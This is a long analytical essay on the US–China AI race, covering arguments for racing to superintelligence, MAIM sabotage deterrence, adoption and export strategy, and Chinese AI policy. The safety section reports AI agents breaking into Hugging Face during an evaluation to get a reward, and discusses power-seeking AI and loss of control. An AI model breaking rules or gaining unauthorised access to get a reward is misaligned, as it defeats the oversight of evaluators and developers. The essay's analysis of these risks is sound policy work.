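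Theft could wipe out a lead much faster. Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that security at American laboratories was so poor that China could steal the key algorithms, and that someone could explain the important ones in an hour-long call. He therefore treated the second premise as conditional, because the United States would lose its lead unless it locked the laboratories down. Graylin doubts that anyone can secure software for long. He cites reports that unauthorised people gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model, and benchmarks on which OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on cyber tasks.

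Graylin also says that the gap between American and Chinese models has shrunk from 12–14 months to two or three, even as the United States tightened its export controls. His current figure is smaller than any of the lags that CAISI, Epoch AI and UK AISI have measured. A shrinking gap also doesn't prove that the controls failed, since it might have shrunk faster without them. But even the measured lags cast doubt on the premise. Aschenbrenner wrote that a two-month lead would leave no margin for safety and that a healthy lead would be something like two years, and the measured lags are much closer to two months.

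### Whose victory would be better?

The fourth premise looks like the easiest to accept. Amodei's main reason for it is that dictators depend on soldiers and police officers to carry out their orders, and some of them refuse. Autonomous drones would not refuse, and AI that reads everyone's messages could find dissenters before they organised. Aschenbrenner adds that a perfectly obedient robotic army would rule out coups and uprisings, so a dictatorship with superintelligence might never end. He says he favours democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are and wants a system that can correct its mistakes.

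If AI lets a ruler govern without the cooperation of soldiers and officials, it could do so in Washington as well as in Beijing. Situational Awareness warns that anyone who held such power would find it hard to resist using it, and Rendall and colleagues object that an American monopoly could empower dictators inside the United States. Amodei ranks democracies with strong AI second on his list of threats, below the Chinese Communist Party, and AI companies fourth. He wants an absolute ban on domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda, and he worries that a few people could command a drone army without anyone else's consent.

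His limits would help most before anyone had a decisive advantage. Laws bind governments because judges, officials and soldiers insist on them, and AI powerful enough to give that advantage would make their cooperation unnecessary. A democracy that planned to win would therefore need to build its safeguards first, which would use up some of its lead.

Amodei's critics also question how he divides the world. A writer in the American magazine Current Affairs mocks his "Good Democracies" and "Bad Autocracies" and objects that he is supplying AI to the American military under a president the writer regards as an imperialist. How a government treats foreigners doesn't tell us how free its own citizens are, but it matters a lot to people in other countries, who would live under American dominance without a vote in American elections.

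Drexel doubts that a winner's values would spread automatically. American engineers built the internet on libertarian principles, but China turned its portion into a system of censorship and surveillance, with help from American companies. He also thinks that American-made AI may erode American values more than it supports them, citing deepfakes, political manipulation aimed at narrow groups of voters, and algorithms that amplify extreme content. Chinese regulations, by contrast, require AI systems to "uphold core socialist values". Drexel considers those values totalitarian, but he thinks Beijing at least knows what it wants its AI to do. He proposes a presidential council or congressional commission to work out what democratic AI should look like.

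None of this shows that a Chinese victory would be as good as an American one, and Drexel clearly thinks it would be worse. A government that can lose an election is safer with great power than one that cannot, as long as it keeps holding elections. The bigger problem is that the premise compares only an American victory with a Chinese one. Drexel thinks that neither country is likely to gain a big enough lead to dominate the other. If he is right, the realistic alternative to an American victory is a world in which nobody wins, and the horrors of a Chinese victory are little help in judging whether that world is worth avoiding.

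### Does a lead make AI safer?

Aschenbrenner defends the fifth premise by arguing that a lead reduces danger. Keeping control of AI smarter than its makers is a hard technical problem, known as the alignment problem, and researchers may need extra time to solve it. He argues that a country two years ahead could use some of its lead to pause for six months during an intelligence explosion.

Aschenbrenner thinks a treaty would be too fragile to provide that time. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union could cut their arsenals safely because each kept thousands of warheads, so a country that cheated by building a few more would gain little. A world without nuclear weapons would be much less stable, because the first country to cheat would gain an enormous advantage. He thinks AI resembles this second case, because a lead of a few months might be decisive. His objection to treaties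 therefore depends on the first two premises.

Tegmark, a physicist at MIT whose group works on AI safety, makes the opposite case, a version of the extinction doctrine. He argues that developers are closer to building AGI than to controlling it, and calls the contest a "suicide race" because both sides lose if either one finishes it. He also expects that an entente would push China to race and that both sides would then cut corners. He would rather have each country set safety standards for its own companies out of self-interest, as countries already do for drugs and aircraft. Developers could sell AI they can control, but they would have to show quantitatively that they can control AGI before deploying it.

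The disagreement is largely about how hard advanced AI will be to control. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. They also cite August 2026 reports by OpenAI and the testing organisation METR on agents that broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, as evidence that AI systems will knowingly violate rules to get a reward. Amodei rejects the view that such behaviour must end in catastrophe. He thinks people who reason from first principles have a poor record of predicting what models do, but he accepts that misalignment is a real risk and that solving it will not be trivial.

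Wanting to win is reasonable for someone as optimistic as Amodei, but not for someone as pessimistic as Tegmark, however bad the rival is. For people between those views, Aschenbrenner's idea of a protective lead is attractive, but the leader has to be willing to use some of that lead for safety. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumed Washington would care about a safety regime, and say they see little concern for alignment in the Trump administration. They also quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" to avoid falling behind. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Wang was then the chief executive of the data company Scale AI. A government that thinks this way would not use any of its lead for safety.

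### How a bid for dominance invites an attack

A rival that fears losing the race has another option besides running faster. It can try to stop the leader. The logic is easiest to follow from the point of view of Chinese officials watching the United States pull ahead:

1. They come to believe that superintelligence would let the United States disarm or dominate China.
2. They also believe that the American lead will soon be too large to close, so waiting makes their position worse.
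3. Sabotaging the American programme now, or even bombing its data centres, begins to look less bad than living under American dominance later.
4. American officials foresee this and consider striking first, or hiding their most important work.
5. Chinese officials notice the secrecy and conclude that they have even less time than they thought.

The first two steps are the first two premises of the argument for racing, as seen from Beijing. Persuading both governments that those premises are true also gives the one that is behind a reason to attack. Aschenbrenner recognised this, writing that the incentives for first strikes would be "tremendous", at least initially, and that countries would want to disable enemy clusters before the enemy pulled away for good.

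In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued that the same logic could be a source of stability. They proposed a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. In their view, no great power should bid for sole control of superintelligence if it knows that others will sabotage the attempt. The sabotage would begin with espionage and covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs. If those failed, a state could move on to open cyberattacks and finally to physical strikes on data centres. They wanted states to make these steps clear to one another, and to build large data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people.

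In a 2025 commentary for RAND, an American think tank, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Mutual assured destruction threatens retaliation for an attack that nobody could miss, whereas Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) threatens a country that has not attacked anyone, based on a judgement about how close its software is to a dangerous threshold. An intelligence agency could easily overestimate or underestimate how close it is.

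Sabotage might also fail. A developer can keep copies of its weights in several places and move its work to other data centres, so an attack might set it back a few months and leave it angrier and more secretive. Threats of physical strikes may not be believable either. Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, also of RAND, examined preventive attacks in a separate 2025 paper. Rendall and colleagues cite it for the point that China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and that it is hard to imagine either going to war to stop the other from doing something that looks harmless.

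Later in 2025, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argued that deterrence can work without certainty and that the alternatives look worse. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, took a middle position and tried to identify what would have to change for MAIM to deter anyone.

Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a threat can deter without being certain. But a threat that is only fairly credible can be dangerous, because a rival may test it and force the state that made it to attack or back down. Whichever side is right about MAIM, the argument for reaching AI first has a problem. If sabotage works, an American bid for dominance will probably provoke it before the bid succeeds. If it doesn't, China can only race as hard as it can or accept defeat, which few great powers have chosen to do.

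### Three risks of a race

Rendall and colleagues bring these objections together in their October 2026 paper, arguing that a country racing to superintelligence could lose the race, trigger a war, or lose control of the AI itself.

Rendall and colleagues spend the least time on the first risk. At most one country can win, and nothing guarantees that it will be the United States. They see no clear sign that China is currently racing to superintelligence, so Washington might also create the competitor it fears by racing.

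They also describe ways a war could start other than preventive attack. A race would speed up military uses of AI and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, and a weaker state might hand nuclear decisions to machines for fear of losing its forces. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system, which partly automated the decision to launch, is a precedent. A model's capability is also harder to verify than missiles, which satellites can photograph, so two governments could each go to war thinking they were stronger. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, where the United States and China already have a reason to fight.

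Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that preventive war is likely. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and most leaders will probably dismiss it as science fiction until they see it. But leaders who dismiss it will also neglect the danger of losing control.

The paper focuses on that third danger because it would harm the winner of the race too, as in Tegmark's suicide race. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race makes it more likely. Developers would have less time for safety research, governments would keep more of their work secret, and the least cautious competitor would set the pace for the rest. Both powers would therefore be better off without the race, whatever they think of each other.

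A shared interest doesn't guarantee cooperation. Aschenbrenner expects treaties to fail because each government would most like its rival to stop while it continues. Rendall and colleagues admit that any agreement would need verification, that states might refuse the necessary monitoring, and that better algorithms may eventually let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware.

So they put more weight on measures that work without trust. No government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so a country that learns how to keep AI under control has a selfish reason to publish the method. The United States did something like this in the Cold War, when it shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation. But unlike a lock on a warhead, which doesn't make the weapon more powerful,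 techniques that make a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it more useful, and a government that believes it is in a race may not want to share them.

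## Leadership through adoption and market share

People who want to reach advanced AI first tend to think the contest ends when somebody builds it. Others think the contest is mostly about what happens afterwards, either how well a country uses AI at home (the adoption view) or how much of the world buys its chips, cloud services and models (the market-share view). Politicians often treat these two views as one, but the views differ on who gains most from a sale. If Indonesia's banks start running on American AI, Indonesia gains most under the adoption view because its economy becomes more productive, while the United States gains most under the market-share view because Indonesia now depends on it.

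### Jeffrey Ding's theory

The best-known defender of the adoption view is Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University. In his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he examines why industrial revolutions have sometimes helped one great power overtake another. He focuses on general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which almost every industry can use.

According to a review published by the IMF (2024), Ding argues against leading-sector theory, which historians such as Paul Kennedy made popular. In that theory, a country rises by entering an important new industry first and earning large profits there while its rivals catch up. Ding thinks the new industry is usually too small to matter so much. If an industry that makes up 2% of an economy doubles in size, national output grows by about 2%, while a technology that makes the rest of the economy 5% more productive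 adds nearly 5%.

Those wider gains arrive slowly, as they did with electricity. By then the inventor's head start has usually gone and companies everywhere can buy or copy the basic machines, but countries still differ in how many people can adapt them to an ordinary business. Ding calls this a country's skill infrastructure, which includes the colleges, training schemes and technical standards that produce large numbers of competent engineers rather than a few brilliant ones. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, he says that technologies only have a significant impact once they spread to their potential users.

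Ding tests the theory on three industrial revolutions. In the first, he attributes Britain's rise more to iron machinery, which many industries adopted over several decades, than to the cotton mills that get much of the credit in the usual account. France had excellent scientists and elite engineering schools, but Britain had more ordinary mechanics who could install and maintain machines.

Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but it was the United States that overtook Britain as the most productive economy. Ding attributes this to machine tools and interchangeable parts, which spread from gun-making to sewing machines and bicycles, and to the growing number of mechanical engineers who knew how to use them.

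Japan is the most useful case for AI, because it did roughly what leading-sector theory recommends. By the 1980s Japanese companies were beating American ones in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected Japan to become the leading economic power, but it never did. According to a review for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, Ding's explanation is that the United States used computers more widely, helped by a broad base of software engineers and computer scientists.

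Three cases are a small sample, and each has other explanations. Japan's property bubble burst and its workforce aged, which would have held the country back however many programmers it had. According to the Elliott School's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a summary from Ding's own university, the book also contains statistical analysis, so the theory doesn't rest on the case studies alone. But the theory assumes that AI will behave like earlier general-purpose technologies, and Ding acknowledges that such forecasts are speculative.

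If Ding is right, a Manhattan Project for AI would be a poor use of public money, and the government would do better to train many more people to put existing AI to work, including at small companies in places like Iowa. He concluded in 2024 that the United States was better placed than China to build the skills AI needs, because its computer scientists were more likely to be spread throughout the economy and Beijing was preoccupied with leading sectors. Beijing has since adopted its AI Plus policy, which aims to spread AI through industry and public services.

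### Who is using AI more?

Adoption is harder to measure than model quality. In the US Census Bureau's regular survey of companies, the share using AI to produce goods or services rose from about 4% in autumn 2023 to nearly 10% in August 2025. The bureau then widened the question to cover any business function, and the share jumped by more than half. Because wording affects the results this much, comparing an American survey with a Chinese one that asks a different question is of little use.

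In 2022, IBM asked IT professionals in several countries whether their companies were using AI. Nearly 60% in China said yes, compared with 25% in the United States. Microsoft's estimates for the second half of 2025 point the other way, with more than a quarter of working-age Americans using generative AI, compared with about a sixth of working-age Chinese. IBM's survey predates ChatGPT, and Microsoft probably has less data on the use of Chinese apps, so I would put little weight on either as a measure of business use today. China's fivefold lead in factory robots is better established, but a robot may use little or no AI.

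Microsoft ranked the United Arab Emirates and Singapore highest for AI use, with more than 60% of working-age people in each using it, although neither is a leading developer of frontier models. This supports Ding's claim that a country can adopt a technology widely without inventing it. But wide use adds to national power in proportion to the size of a country's economy, so few expect Singapore to become a great power.

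### Could better models speed up adoption?

Adoption was slow in the past because people had to do the adapting. A factory owner who wanted to benefit from electric motors had to redesign the building. AI reaches a company over its existing internet connection, and a capable agent can do some of the adapting itself, for example by reading the company's old software and writing the code that connects it to a new system. A country with the best agents might therefore need fewer of Ding's engineers. If an agent could eventually do an employee's whole job, companies could put it to work without much reorganising, and a lead in invention would quickly become a lead in adoption.

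There is some evidence for this. Anthropic already leaves most of its programming to AI, which is very fast adoption compared with that of electricity. But Anthropic's staff understand AI, and its main product is software. A hospital has to protect patients' records, decide who is responsible for mistakes and persuade doctors to work differently, and a more capable model doesn't remove any of these tasks.

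The short gap between American and Chinese models also weakens the objection. If better models make adoption easy, Chinese companies will be able to adopt nearly as easily four to nine months later, often with free open weights. A few months' head start won't matter much unless early users gain something that latecomers cannot recover, such as control of a market. The objection is strongest for those who expect the gap to widen, while those who expect it to stay small should still worry more about skills.

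### The case for market share

The market-share view is more popular in Washington. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, told a summit in September 2025 that the United States needed a "metric for winning" and that his was market share, according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers*. David Sacks has similarly described winning as a world that runs mostly on American chips and models. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued that if American companies abandon a market, Huawei will fill it and developers will learn to build on Huawei's products. Nvidia benefits most from this argument, since it makes selling Nvidia's chips a national strategy.

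Huang's point about developers is the best-supported part of the argument. Programmers learn the tools that work on the chips they have and use those tools to write software. Later buyers choose the same chips because the software already runs on them. This is how Nvidia's CUDA platform became so hard to displace.

Lu and Winter-Levy (2025), in *The Other AI Race*, extend the argument to cloud computing. A country that wants to leave an established cloud provider has to pay for new infrastructure and software and retrain its workers, so the first supplier may keep its position for a long time and sell other products to the same customers. American companies can spend the revenue on research, which helps them stay ahead at the frontier. Lu and Winter-Levy also expect the US government to gain influence over other countries' rules on data and model safety, learn more about who is developing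 what, and be able to deny adversaries access.

The claim about rules often takes a stronger form. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* holds that American standards will spread with American technology and determine "the values and victors of the future". The Washington Examiner's *America has a plan to win the AI export race* argues that when a health ministry buys American diagnostic tools, it also adopts American standards for privacy and accountability, a choice that becomes "nearly impossible to reverse".

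Supporters of this view care more about having the most widely used model than the best one. Muhaj and Kennedy argue in *The AI Race Will Be Won in the Market* (2026) that frontier models are expensive and sell in small volumes, while most customers want something affordable that works in their language and on their existing infrastructure. They fear that American companies will keep the high end of the market and lose the rest. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An Allied World on the American AI Stack* (2026) adds that companies left to themselves will sell to lucrative customers, who may not be the strategically important ones. It recommends that the US government concentrate on treaty allies and on undecided countries in the Global South.

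### The July 2025 plan and the exports programme

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, "Winning the Race", published on 23 July 2025, contains both of the views in this section. Its three parts cover speeding up innovation, building infrastructure, and leading in diplomacy and security. The innovation part says that slow adoption, especially by large established organisations, is holding the country back, which is close to Ding's argument. The diplomacy part calls for exporting the whole AI stack to any country willing to join an American alliance, so that these countries do not turn to a rival. The plan also calls for stricter enforcement of export controls.

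According to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025), the administration had just decided to let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China, which angered many national security experts. The plan does not resolve that tension.

On the same day, President Trump signed Executive Order 14320, which created the American AI Exports Program. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, describes its aims as making the United States the world's AI supplier, drawing partners into an American-led ecosystem and countering Chinese influence. It works as follows:

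1. Companies form a consortium that can supply all five layers the government asks for: hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. An American company has to lead it, and the rules bar firms from countries of concern, according to the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia*. Companies from allied countries can take part.
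2. Officials review the proposal, and the commerce secretary decides whether to designate it.
3. American diplomats and trade officials put the designated packages on a "menu" for foreign governments and companies.
4. When a buyer is interested, the consortium gets help from the government in negotiations, faster review of its export licences and priority referrals for federal financing.

The Department of Commerce's *AI Consortia* also describes an "on-demand" route for companies that have already found a deal. These companies need to supply only the layers the deal requires.

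The first round of applications closed on 30 June 2026 with 78 proposals, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) reported that a Commerce official said this was three times what the department had expected, and that officials warned they were short of staff. On 16 November the department named the first 33 consortia. By then it had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, where "SI" is the government's loose term for AI in general. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reported that the on-demand route would open for applications on 30 November.

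The programme had produced a list of sellers by late November, sixteen months after the order. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* points out that designation is not an export contract. Several companies lead more than one consortium, so the 33 consortia have only 19 lead companies.

It is hard to tell how much the programme will add. Microsoft and IBM found foreign customers without it, and Salesforce says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, think the programme's logic is sound but warn that it could approve deals that the industry would pursue anyway. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, had proposed spending public money only on strategically important exports that private companies would not otherwise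 have delivered. A good test would be whether the programme leads to data centres in countries like Nigeria, which has more than 19,000 technology start-ups but where no large American cloud company had a full-scale data centre in mid-2025.

### How locked in are the customers?

The United States starts with a strong position in hardware and cloud computing. Lu and Winter-Levy reported that Amazon, Microsoft and Google held 59% of the world's capacity in hyperscale data centres (the very large facilities that cloud companies run) in 2025. They also noted that only the United States could export advanced AI chips in large quantities.

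DeepSeek's app became the most downloaded in 140 markets within weeks of its release in early 2025. Downloads tend to overstate market share, because many people try an app once and forget about it. Microsoft later estimated that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions. In Southeast Asia, Chinese cloud companies typically charge 20–40% less than American ones, and China's state banks lend readily for digital infrastructure. Alibaba says its Qwen3 models support 119 languages and dialects, while Meta's Llama 4 covers twelve. Lu and Winter-Levy are not sure that Qwen is that much better at languages, but they think the claim shows which customers Alibaba is after.

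These market shares may not last. A company that reaches a model over the internet can often switch suppliers by changing a few lines of code, because many developers accept requests in the format that OpenAI made popular. It then has to check that the new model does the job, which usually takes days or weeks. Chinese developers can therefore lose customers such as Polsia, which MiniMax won, as easily as they gained them. Switching may become harder as agents build up a memory of how a company works and connect to more of its systems, since a new supplier would have to start again.

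Switching cloud providers is harder, and switching chips is harder still. But Chinese chips took much of China's market from Nvidia within about three years, once American restrictions and pressure from Beijing gave companies a reason to accept worse software. "Nearly impossible to reverse" is therefore too strong, at least for a large country whose government is determined to switch, though it may be accurate for a health ministry with a small budget.

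The layers of the stack can also come from different countries. A bank in Jakarta could run a Chinese model on Nvidia chips in an American company's data centre. The United States would keep most of its leverage in that case, because it supplies the layers that are hard to replace. This is an argument for directing government support to cloud and chips, and a reason not to panic about downloads of Chinese models.

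Leverage has a drawback, however, because customers can see it too. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, promised foreign governments at a summit in India that American companies would build infrastructure for them: "They build it; it's yours." But Lu and Winter-Levy count the ability to cut off access as one of the benefits of exporting. These claims cannot both be fully true, because Washington has less control over infrastructure that really belongs to the buyer. If Washington keeps control, a cautious buyer will want a second supplier. Muhaj and Kennedy think that unpredictable access rules are already pushing countries towards alternatives. They suggest giving local telecoms and software companies a share of the work, so that they have a reason to defend the arrangement. That would probably help, but companies that learned to run the system would also be better able to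 replace it.

### When the customer is a rival

The objections are strongest when the market is China. Amodei told the same Axios summit that selling advanced chips there was "mortgaging our future as a country", because chips may be the only advantage the United States still has. The claim that revenue pays for research is a weak reply. Nvidia spent about 10% of its revenue on research and development in its 2025 financial year. At that rate, $10 billion of sales to Chinese laboratories would add about $1 billion to Nvidia's research budget and $10 billion worth of chips to China's computing power.

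Even that $1 billion depends on sales in China adding to Nvidia's total sales. Cloud companies have more demand than they can meet and memory is scarce, so Nvidia may be selling chips in China that it would otherwise have sold in the United States. In that case its revenue hardly changes, and the main effect is to move compute from the United States to China.

Huang's argument about habits is a better reply. If Chinese developers keep using CUDA, Huawei will have a harder time building a rival platform that it could later sell to everyone else. That could justify losing some advantage now, but only if American sales would keep Chinese buyers from switching. Beijing wants its companies to use domestic chips whether or not Nvidia's are available, so Chinese companies may well use American chips to keep up while building their own.

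At the summit, Lisa Su, chief executive of Nvidia's competitor AMD, took a position between the two. She said that the most advanced chips should stay under export controls and that the United States should still get its technology "out into the world". Most supporters of the market-share view could accept this, because most of the world is outside China. But Krishnan's measure counts a sale in Beijing the same as a sale in Brazil. Ding's theory does distinguish between them, and it gives exporters reason for concern. If power comes from using AI across a whole economy, a rival that buys American chips and puts them to work gains more from the deal than the company that sold them.

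## How China's government and experts see AI

Chinese leaders say in public that they want roughly what Ding recommends, an economy that uses AI everywhere. President Xi Jinping argued for this at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, where he grouped AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet and called it "a new engine of world economic growth" (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi, 2026). Officials also want AI that foreigners cannot cut off, that does not weaken the Communist Party's hold on the country, and that gives China more say over international rules. These aims sometimes conflict, and Chinese policy is easier to understand once you know which one is taking priority.

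### AI Plus and its targets

The fullest plan for growth is AI Plus, which China's cabinet, the State Council, published in August 2025. *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) covers science, industry, consumption, public well-being, government and global cooperation, and sets goals for three dates.

| By | Goal |
| --- | --- |
| 2027 | over 70% penetration of new smart devices and AI agents |
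| 2030 | over 90% adoption of the same devices and agents, with the "intelligent economy" a major source of growth |
| 2035 | an "intelligent economy and smart society" throughout China |

None of these goals concerns how capable Chinese models should be. The percentages are also vague, because 70% could refer to people, companies or devices. The list of smart devices includes AI-powered phones and computers, so China could get much closer to the target simply as people replace their phones.

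The State Council addressed the document to ministries and provincial governments, which write their own programmes to carry it out. The council tells them to tolerate failed experiments, to use public procurement and state capital to support AI, and to favour uses that create jobs or ease labour shortages. Universities may give students course credit for contributing to open-source projects. One programme written to carry out the document is the *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Under this programme, officials want factories to make deep use of three to five general-purpose models, and they plan to select 1,000 companies as benchmarks for the rest.

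Beijing reports fast progress in AI. Adoption in major Chinese industries had passed 80% by July 2026, according to information released before the Shanghai conference and relayed in The Nation's *Xi unveils four-pillar global AI governance plan* (2026). That figure is hard to interpret without a definition of adoption, since a company might count as an adopter if one department uses a chatbot. Xinhua, the state news agency, gives a more concrete figure in *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), putting China's core AI industries at over 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025. That is a little under 1% of the country's output, and if Ding is right, the rest of the economy matters more.

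### Self-reliance and control

Huawei's loss of access to TSMC taught Chinese officials that a foreign government could cripple a leading Chinese company. The State Council therefore wants breakthroughs in domestic AI chips and their software, and a national network that moves computing work to western China, where land and electricity are relatively cheap. In ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society says both governments are trying to ensure the other "cannot establish a tech chokepoint over them".

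DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a forum of specialists hosted by Stanford University, notes that Beijing has tried to advance in high technology for decades. American export controls made this ambition more urgent but did not create it.

The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety (protection from accidents) and security (protection from deliberate harm). An official who promises *anquan* AI may mean protection from a model that behaves unpredictably, a foreign hacker or a chatbot that criticises the Party. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, has warned that misuse of AI could endanger political security, ideological stability and critical infrastructure, according to Vesti.bg's *Китай отговори*, a Bulgarian report that draws on Bloomberg.

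The government also wants to use AI to keep control of its citizens. AI Plus includes better early warning for the police, "precise identification of information" online and a greater ability to apply AI in "maintaining and shaping national security". When Chinese officials call for strict AI governance, they may therefore have political control in mind. They may well also worry about losing control of AI, as Western safety researchers do, because a government that fears losing its hold over its citizens has good reason to.

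### The five-year plan

In March 2026, China's legislature passed the 15th Five-Year Plan, the country's main policy blueprint for 2026–2030. The draft mentioned AI more than 50 times, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *15th Five Year Plan (2026-2030) mentions artificial intelligence*. The draft also promised "extraordinary measures" to help China become a global leader in AI, quantum technology and other advanced fields, as MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reported. Meicen Sun, a researcher quoted there, sees a change of mood from five years earlier, when, she says, Chinese science policymakers still talked about catching up with the United States and not falling too far behind.

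Self-reliance in science and technology is one of the plan's main themes, as Harris (2026) also notes in *Plenums and Plans in China*. The government promises support for domestic chips, very large computing clusters and open-source communities. *China Elevates 'AI Plus' in Five-Year Plan*, from the news aggregator Particle, describes a goal of integrating AI into 90% of the economy by 2030. This is probably a garbled version of the AI Plus target, which concerns devices and agents and is far less ambitious.

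In the *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, translated by EUCLERA, a project on Chinese legal reform, the goal of the part on industry is to strengthen "the real economy". The order of its contents shows the planners' priorities, with a chapter on upgrading traditional industries first and emerging industries second.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

The argument for being the first to reach advanced AI assumes that a rival is also trying to reach it. China is the obvious candidate, and the best evidence comes from its companies. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his company's goal was AGI. Eddie Wu of Alibaba went further in September 2025, calling AGI only a starting point and saying the ultimate goal was a superintelligence that could improve itself. The size of Alibaba's planned data centres also suggests that it wants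 to do more than sell chatbots to retailers.

Political leaders use competitive language as well. The 2017 plan set a date for leading the world in AI, and the phrase "extraordinary measures" suggests the government wants to be first. In the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (Hass, Chan and Edelman, 2026), R. David Edelman, a former White House official, says the idea of a race is "more baked into the dynamic in China" than in the United States. He thinks American politicians mostly use it to justify policies they already favour.

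But officials are usually competing to apply AI in the economy rather than to build superintelligence. In October 2025 the Party's leaders called for China to seize the commanding heights of AI, a phrase that referred to its application in industry. Chan describes China as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that its leaders expect AI to transform the economy but don't share Silicon Valley's fixation on human-level intelligence. Kulacki (2025), in *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, reports a similar view from a Chinese AI expert at a meeting in Tokyo. The expert said that the largest Chinese companies were pursuing AGI, but AGI was not driving Party policy or local governments' investments. Most firms were chasing revenue, often through robots and other products for factories.

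Kulacki's account is useful but limited evidence, because he does not name the expert and works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which co-hosted the meeting to promote cooperation. The founders' statements deserve similar caution, because promising superintelligence helps attract investors and ambitious young researchers in Hangzhou as well as in San Francisco.

The biggest American companies far outspend Alibaba, and no published Chinese programme comes close to closing the gap. This might mean that Beijing doesn't want to race, or that it can't, because China cannot buy enough advanced chips. Chinese companies' habit of publishing their best models is better evidence that Beijing doesn't expect the first superintelligence to decide the balance of power, since a government that expected those models to bring a decisive advantage would have little reason to let rivals download them.

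The public record therefore suggests that China is a fast follower in AI. Chinese companies work hard to stay within months of the frontier, a few of their founders hope to pass it, and the state puts most of its effort into using what they build. In Sullivan and Feldman's scheme, this is closer to "not racing". But the distinction matters less than it seems, because companies this close to the frontier could start racing quickly.

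### What outsiders cannot see

The Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, does not publish its arguments. The documents that foreigners can read are mostly instructions to lower officials on matters such as how many factories to modernise. A secret military project to build superintelligence would not appear in AI Plus even if it existed, because those officials would not need to know about it. Chinese academics at foreign conferences may be sincere, but they know what they can safely say and may not know what the security services are doing.

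The largest gap in the evidence concerns the armed forces. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, said the People's Liberation Army (PLA) wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its adversaries. That is an ambition for faster command systems, and we can't infer the PLA's views on superintelligence from it.

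American intelligence agencies can look for the chips and electricity that a frontier training run needs, which are harder to hide than intentions. But this evidence is ambiguous, because the large clusters that Beijing is building for AI Plus could also train a secret model. More revealing signs would be chips moving from commercial clouds to a few guarded sites, leading researchers disappearing from public life, or the best laboratories suddenly no longer publishing their weights. Even if none of these happened, China's leaders might simply be undecided. Aschenbrenner predicts that they will race once they understand the stakes, and evidence about current policy cannot refute a prediction about the future.

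### Beijing's reply to calls for a slowdown

Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026 forced Beijing to comment on the pace of AI development. He asked developers to slow down and said a global slowdown would require China's cooperation. He also called a Chinese lead in AI a "grave danger" and wanted to keep restricting China's access to chips and chip-making equipment.

Two days later, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). The state-run Global Times more bluntly called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for containing China. Relations were already sour because American security agencies had just accused Chinese developers of "malicious" distillation of American models. China's Commerce Ministry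 called the claims groundless and accused Washington of seeking a monopoly.

Guo's words were in effect a rejection of the slowdown, as news reports said, but he had attacked the tone and the rivalry without saying whether AI was moving too fast. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) reported that when he was asked again the next day, he said AI's "incredible speed" made it more important to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control". He pointed to the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which Chinese authorities had released the day before with an updated classification of risks. Xi had said in July that AI should remain "always under human control". So Beijing accepts that AI might escape human control, but it has not accepted that slowing down is the remedy.

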